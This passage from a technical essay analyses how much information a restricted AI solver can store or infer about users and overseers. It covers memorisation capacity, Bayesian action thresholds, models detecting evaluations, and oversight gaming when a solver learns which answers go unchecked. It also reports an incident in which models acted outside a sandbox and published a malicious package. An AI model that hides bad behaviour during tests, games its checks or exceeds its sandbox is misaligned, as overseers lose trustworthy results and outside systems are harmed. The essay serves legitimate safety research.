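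These models could also use the facts to answer questions, which is a stricter standard than the random-string method's, which counts any improvement in prediction. This difference may explain part of the gap. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Putting a special marker before the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of two. A standard header on a company's problems might have the same effect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

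Several groups repeated the measurement in 2026. Tan and colleagues came closest to replicating it, with 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained a whole model. They also tested *LoRA adapters*, small sets of new parameters that developers train on top of an unchanged model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained models on random facts and required perfect recall (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026). Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random sequences of 100 binary digits and accepted 90% accuracy (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, 2026).

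| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 |
| Morris and co-authors | Random strings | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on a small model | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
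| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest, so "3.6 bits" describes particular models and training methods. Capacity also varies with where the parameters are in a model. Tan and colleagues attached three adapters of about 37,000 parameters each to different parts of the same network and measured between 2.03 and 3.06 bits per parameter.

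Basareh and colleagues also dispute that the number of facts a model memorises is proportional to its number of parameters, and they attribute that earlier finding to too little training and tuning. Their evidence concerns the parameters outside the embedding table, the part of a model that holds a list of numbers for each token. Their largest dataset contained 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and a model with only 4,617 parameters outside the table memorised all of it. That is about 150 bits per parameter, far more than the computer uses to store each one. However, the table held another 316,000 parameters, and including them brings the figure down to 2.2. A developer who calculates a ceiling must therefore count every parameter that training can change.

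These figures show how much one training method stored, so they are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold. When Tan and colleagues stopped training the small model, their measurements were still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time. A guaranteed upper limit has to be based on the number of binary digits in the parameters instead. Morris's team proved that memorisation can't exceed the entropy of the parameters, and a parameter with 16 binary digits has at most 16 bits of entropy.

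Developers can lower that limit by rounding the model's parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8-bit precision after training lost none of the stored facts, while rounding to 4-bit precision left a capacity of about 0.7 bits per parameter.

### What fits in an update

At the measured rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, a training update that changes a million parameters could hold about 3.6 million bits. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the update cannot hold more than 16 million. Singling out one living person takes 33 bits, which would fit in ten parameters at the measured rate.

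The table extends this to other updates. It uses 3.6 bits per parameter, except for the adapter, where it uses Tan and colleagues' more cautious figure of 2. The guaranteed limit assumes 16 bits per parameter.

| What training changes | Parameters | Estimated capacity | Certain limit | People the estimated capacity could single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimal update | 13 | 47 bits | 208 bits | 1 |
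| A small update | 1 million | 3.6 million bits | 16 million bits | 109,000 |
| A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 40 million | 80 million bits | 640 million bits | 2.4 million |
| The whole model | 7 billion | 25 billion bits | 112 billion bits | 760 million |

The first row is a real case from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which improved a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40% to 50%, while training all its parameters raised it to 55%. A domain-restricted solver could therefore benefit from an update small enough to put a meaningful ceiling on how much it can store about users' goals.

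In the earlier example, a thousand users have independent 20-bit goals. If the solver keeps only this update from their problems, the total Shannon leakage can't exceed 208 bits, an average of about 0.2 bits per user. The leakage may be uneven, though, since the update could hold ten users' goals in full and nothing about the other 990.

Protecting each user requires a much smaller store. If a guess starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the store must hold just under 10 bits to keep that chance at or below one in a thousand, the limit used earlier for field names. A single 16-digit parameter takes more than 10 bits.

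### How much of the room training uses

Ordinary training may use very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. They measured how much better it predicted the answers in its training set than answers it hadn't seen, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other problems. When the adapter learned by imitating correct answers, it stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, out of a capacity of 4.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

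The base model could already solve 77% of such problems, so it had little to memorise. In a second experiment, the researchers planted 36 random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, as answers to questions about invented users.

| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored per identifier, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

Training made three passes through the set, so the model processed even the rarest identifiers three times. An adapter can therefore store most of a secret that appears four times while using very little of its capacity.

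With reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, the adapter stored none of the identifiers because the model never produced one by chance and so was never rewarded for one. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that this kind of training generally needs little capacity. A yes-or-no reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits.

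That number isn't a second ceiling on what a solver learns about its users, because the update depends on the text of the problem and the attempted answer as well as on the reward. In the addition experiment, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, and Tan and colleagues point out that a rewarded attempt contains the whole answer. The experiment doesn't show how much either method would store about a user's problem, because the planted identifiers were in the answers, whereas users' goals would be in the problems they send.

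A developer also cannot assume that a clue is safe just because it appears only once. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorise new sequences faster after training on others, even when the sequences have nothing in common. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some new 100-digit sequences after a single presentation once it had been trained on another set of random sequences. That model was trained only to memorise, so a solver trained on mathematics may not improve in the same way.

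### What belongs in the count

Only changes made to the solver's memory after contact with users count towards the ceiling. A solver with a trillion parameters that never change stores nothing about its users in those parameters. If the parameters do change, restoring a copy saved before the first query erases anything they stored about users. Like min-capacity, the ceiling doesn't limit what the solver could already guess from its original training.

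The ceiling applies to one version of the solver at a time. If the developer overwrites the same 13 parameters every month, the current version never holds more than 208 bits about past queries. Someone who keeps all twelve versions from a year could have up to 2,496 bits.

Before looking at the queries, the developer also has to decide which parameters may change. If training can pick any ten out of 7 billion, the choice of parameters can carry about 305 bits, in addition to the information in their new values.

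Much of what a deployed solver retains lies outside its parameters. While it works on a problem, it has the full text in its *context* (the material it can currently read). During that time, a ceiling on its parameters doesn't limit what it can infer. Some systems keep notes about each user between sessions, or cache the results of processing a text for reuse. Others write logs that the solver can search. A one-megabyte log holds 8 million bits, more than twice the estimated capacity of a million parameters. The developer has to add up the capacity of every store the solver can reach later, including any files it can write with its tools.

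Users can also unknowingly store information for the solver. If the solver includes a detail from one session in its answer and the user pastes that answer into a later problem, the solver receives the detail again even though the developer has erased everything on the solver's side.

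## When a few bits are enough

The 13-parameter update in the previous section can hold 208 bits about users. That is very little by the standards of a language model, but some secrets take only one bit to reveal. How much harm a single bit can do depends on the solver's prior probabilities and the probability threshold at which it acts.

### How much evidence a cautious solver needs

Take the earlier solver that could interfere with a laboratory or leave it alone, and suppose that interfering gains b if the laboratory is breaking codes and loses c if it isn't. If the solver gives codebreaking a probability of p, interfering pays when

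p × b > (1 − p) × c,

which means when p is above c/(b + c). With equal stakes, the threshold is 50%. A solver that stands to lose 99 times what it could gain waits until it is 99% sure.

Evidence is easiest to count in odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, and 99% is odds of 99 to 1. An observation that is twice as likely from a codebreaking laboratory as from any other doubles the odds, which counts as one bit of evidence. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 99% means multiplying the odds by 99 × 999 = 98,901. That takes 16.6 bits, so seventeen independent one-bit clues are enough.

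| Starting belief | Evidence needed to reach 80% | Evidence needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.0 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 10% | 5.2 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 50% | 2.0 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 75% | 0.4 bits | 5.0 bits |

In this section, a bit is the amount of evidence that doubles the odds, whereas earlier sections counted bits of Shannon information. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit of Shannon information, but evidence measured by odds has no upper limit because certainty corresponds to infinite odds. The number of bits a solver needs before it acts depends on how far its starting belief is from its threshold. If yes and no start out equally likely, a solver that acts when it is two-thirds sure needs only one bit.

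A well-calibrated solver seldom becomes sure of something rare, because its later beliefs must average out to its prior. If it starts out giving a 1 in 1,000 chance that a session comes from a codebreaking laboratory, it can reach 99% in at most one session in 990. But those sessions could include nearly every session that does come from such a laboratory.

### One problem can settle the matter

In the laboratory's table, only codebreaking teams send number theory. If one laboratory in 1,000 is breaking codes and the rest are split evenly among the other three purposes, about one problem in 1,333 is number theory. A single such problem raises the solver's probability that the laboratory is breaking codes from 0.1% to 100%.

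On average, a problem leaks only 0.008 bits of Shannon information about whether the laboratory that sent it is breaking codes. Yet a codebreaking laboratory has a 75% chance of exposing itself with its first problem and a 99.6% chance of doing so within its first four.

The coarser interface, which labels problems only as "continuous" or "discrete", removes the sudden jump. One "discrete" problem raises the probability the solver assigns to codebreaking from 0.1% to 0.3%. But a codebreaking team sends only discrete problems, and the sixteenth in a row raises that probability above 99%. The coarser interface therefore only delays exposure, but the delay is still useful if the solver's memory is cleared after ten problems.

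Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi capture such jumps in *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (2022) with *max-case g-leakage*, the solver's best expected gain after the most revealing observation divided by its best expected gain beforehand. When the four purposes are equally likely and the solver tries to name the right one, this ratio is 4, or 2 bits, which is twice the average leakage. The three authors also prove that, for a given prior and non-negative payoffs, the ratio can't exceed the *lift*, the largest factor by which any observation raises the probability of any secret. For the laboratories with one codebreaker in 1,000, the lift is 1,000, or about 10 bits.

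If the analyst allows every prior as well, the largest possible ratio is e^ε, where ε is the parameter of local differential privacy. This gives ε a concrete meaning, but ε isn't a reliable guide to any one attack. Fernandes and colleagues compare two ways of adding noise to a survey answer of "yes", "maybe" or "no". The first reports the true answer 3/5 of the time and each of the others 1/5 of the time. The second treats the answers as points on a scale. It reports a true "yes" or "no" correctly 2/3 of the time and each of the other answers 1/6 of the time. For a true "maybe", it picks one of the three answers at random.

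| How much an observer gains | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| One guess, equally likely answers, average observation | 1.80 times | 1.67 times |
| One guess, equally likely answers, worst observation | 1.80 times | 1.71 times |
| Any prior, any non-negative payoffs, worst observation | 3 times | 4 times |

The first method is safer as measured by ε, but the second is safer against someone who makes one guess with no prior knowledge, even when that person sees the worst observation.

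Worst-observation measures are less suited to query streams because they ignore how often an observation occurs. A message that reveals everything once in a billion sessions counts as much as one that does so every day. These measures can also be high when an observation reveals something harmless with certainty. The coarser interface has an infinite ε because a "continuous" problem proves that the sender isn't breaking codes, a fact that few laboratories would mind revealing.

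### Is this a test?

Some of the most consequential secrets are about the developer rather than the user. One is whether a problem comes from a safety test or from real use, which is at most one bit of information. A solver that can tell the difference could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so the test result would mean little.

Language models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

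This score sets a lower limit on the accuracy a guesser can reach using a model's ratings. If the score is A, there is a cut-off at which the share of tests caught exceeds the share of real conversations wrongly flagged by at least 1 − √(2 − 2A), which is 0.53 for the best model. If tests and real conversations are equally likely, a guesser using that model's ratings with this cut-off would be right at least 77% of the time on these transcripts, a min-entropy leakage of at least 0.61 bits. For the weakest models, the leakage is at least 0.39 bits.

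Other methods give similar results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of internal states could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can also largely distinguish the two, although it had seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Representing the distinction and acting on it are different abilities, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which ability they measure.

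As Li and colleagues acknowledge, asking a model directly assumes that it answers honestly, and nobody has tested that assumption. A model that planned to behave differently in tests would have a reason to pretend it couldn't recognise them.

Whether a conversation is a test or real is one bit, and how much of it leaks depends heavily on the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If tests and real conversations were equally likely, it would be right 96.8% of the time, a min-entropy leakage of 0.95 bits. It would be about 85 times as likely to label a real conversation "real" as to give a test that label, so the label would provide 6.4 bits of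 evidence and raise the probability that a conversation is real from 50% to 98.8%.

The researchers also built more realistic tests by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. Judged by those labels alone, the leakage is about 0.004 bits. A detector trained to spot simulated replies might find more leakage.

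*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the environment, which developers can remove, and those in the task itself, which may be unavoidable. Many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the subject alone, even in a realistic environment.

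A solver restricted to one domain might have more trouble telling tests from real use. GPT-5.2 relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions, and some of the real conversations it mistook for tests were requests for help with school assignments. If users send only bare mathematics, real problems and test problems could look the same, though none of these studies tested that.

A realistic test lets the developer see what the solver does when it thinks the consequences are real, but it doesn't correct bad behavior.

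### When the clues are there and the model discounts them

Hiding the difference between tests and reality can also backfire. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

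The model had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning about only 1% of them. A measure based on the channel would indicate that the secret had leaked many times over, but the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

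Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of reality just before it committed to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

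This pattern resembles what a very high threshold would produce. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the model was reckless about harm. On either reading, the theorems' solver, which updates by Bayes' rule and acts on the result, is a poor description of this model, because the beliefs it states are a poor guide to what it will do.

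The harm here happened because the model treated a real situation as an exercise. Another model in the incidents stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, although in most replays it carried on. A developer would want to make it clear to models like these that the consequences are real, but would want to hide this from a solver that saves its bad behaviour for real use. Revealing the same bit can therefore cause harm or prevent it, depending on the solver, and a leakage figure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

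### Will anyone check the answer?

A solver may also care whether anyone will look at its work. A developer checks one answer in ten at random, and the solver can either do each job properly or take a shortcut that gains it 1 if nobody checks and costs it 20 if somebody does. Without further information, a shortcut is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

so the solver never takes one. Now let the problems give away which answers will be checked, perhaps because the developer checks only problems with known solutions. The solver takes the shortcut on the other 90%. The secret contains just 0.47 bits of Shannon entropy, and losing it turns a fully effective deterrent into a useless one.

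This solver starts out 90% sure that nobody will check, and its threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Even a partial clue is enough to cross that threshold, because the solver needs only 1.2 bits of evidence.

Models show some sign of responding to this kind of fact. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 incident and asked the model about its actions. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic considers the effect small.

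OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses *metagaming* to mean written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and *oversight gaming* to mean acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and in up to 76% of its samples from one group of tests. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning, so low counts of metagaming may become harder to trust.

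This secret is easier to protect than most. If the developer draws the sample only after the answers arrive, the problems can't reveal which of them will be sampled. In mathematics, a developer could even run a proof checker on every answer, which would leave the solver nothing to find out.

### Why a small leak may not matter

The examples so far assume a solver that could do damage if it knew a little more. A few bits are little help to a solver that starts with almost no chance of success. By the bound on non-negative gains, ten bits can multiply its best expected gain by at most 1,024. A one-in-a-trillion chance of doing harm would rise to at most about one in a billion, so the additive leakage is negligible.

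Two things weaken this argument. A chance of one in a billion is small for a single session, but a service that runs a million sessions a day would average one success every 2.7 years. The bound also doesn't cover solvers with something to lose, such as one that does nothing until it learns that it can act safely.

A more basic objection is that a solver with no goals of its own has no use for the bit. If it would give the same answer whatever it believed about the user, its leakage is zero under any measure based on its own gains. This is a good reason to prefer such designs, but developers can't yet confirm that a particular model has no such goals. Having no private goals may also not be enough to prevent harm. The models in Anthropic's four incidents did harm while pursuing their assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond completing the exercise.

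Rohin Shah objects that withholding information about what people want limits how useful an AI can be. An untrained AI could do almost anything, and each bit of this information halves the remaining possibilities. An instruction such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies a few bits. Getting the behaviour people want takes far more, and the most useful AI will be the one that receives and correctly interprets the most. On this view, proposals that seem to work without human models give that impression only because they describe how the AI stays safe, not how it becomes useful.

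The counting bound makes this precise for query streams. An interface that passes at most ten bits per request can distinguish at most 1,024 requests, so users can ask for at most 1,024 different jobs. That may be enough for a service that looks up known theorems, but not for one that solves new equations. Shah's objection is even stronger for tasks like the city transport system, where the specification has to describe people. In pure mathematics, most of the bits the solver needs are in the equation, and few need to concern the person who sent it.

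Shah and Scott Garrabrant discussed the question in 2021. Garrabrant saw two separate risks, an AI that manipulates people and an AI that learns to think in the wrong way because people oversee it badly. Both deserve some effort, and far fewer researchers work on avoiding human models than on improving oversight. The two aims also conflict, because an AI whose reasoning people supervise closely is likely to learn about its supervisors. Shah thought success was much less likely without much human modelling and wanted more work on oversight, but he agreed that it is worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

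They mostly didn't discuss usefulness, so the conversation doesn't settle Shah's main objection. An idea's neglect is a reason for someone to study it, but it doesn't show that the idea will work. Still, the point they agreed on is enough to make leakage worth measuring, because an AI confined to engineering still gets its problems from people.

### What a leakage budget has to specify

Whether a budget of ten bits is strict or generous depends on the secret, the solver's starting belief and how confident it must be before it acts. The table shows this for two of the secrets above, with budgets chosen for illustration.

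| | Is the laboratory breaking codes? | Will this answer go unchecked? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.1% | 90% |
| Solver acts above | 99% | 95% |
| Evidence needed | 16.6 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Budget, at the worst observation | 10 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Period it covers | Everything the solver remembers | One problem |
| Highest belief the budget allows | 51% | 93% |

The second secret's budget is twenty times smaller, so it is much closer to its threshold than the first. The developer therefore has to list the secrets separately, including facts about testing and oversight that no user would think of as private. Each secret's limit also has to cover a period that matches the solver's memory, because a limit of ten bits per session does little if the solver can search last month's logs.

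The budget must distinguish the bits the solver needs for the task from those it doesn't. It should also specify which direction of belief is dangerous, because a developer may want to limit evidence that a conversation is a test while making it obvious that a target is real.

The laboratory can use these entries to set a rule that software can enforce. Under the coarser interface, eight "discrete" problems supply 9.6 bits of evidence for codebreaking. A ninth would raise the total to 10.6 and exceed the budget, so the interface must erase the solver's memory after eight. This calculation requires a known table. For free text, the developer could detect a breach of the budget but not rule one out.

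The threshold is the hardest value to estimate because it depends on what the solver stands to gain and lose. If the solver acts at 50% confidence instead of 99%, it needs just under 10 bits starting from a prior of 1 in 1,000, so the ten-bit budget no longer prevents it from acting.
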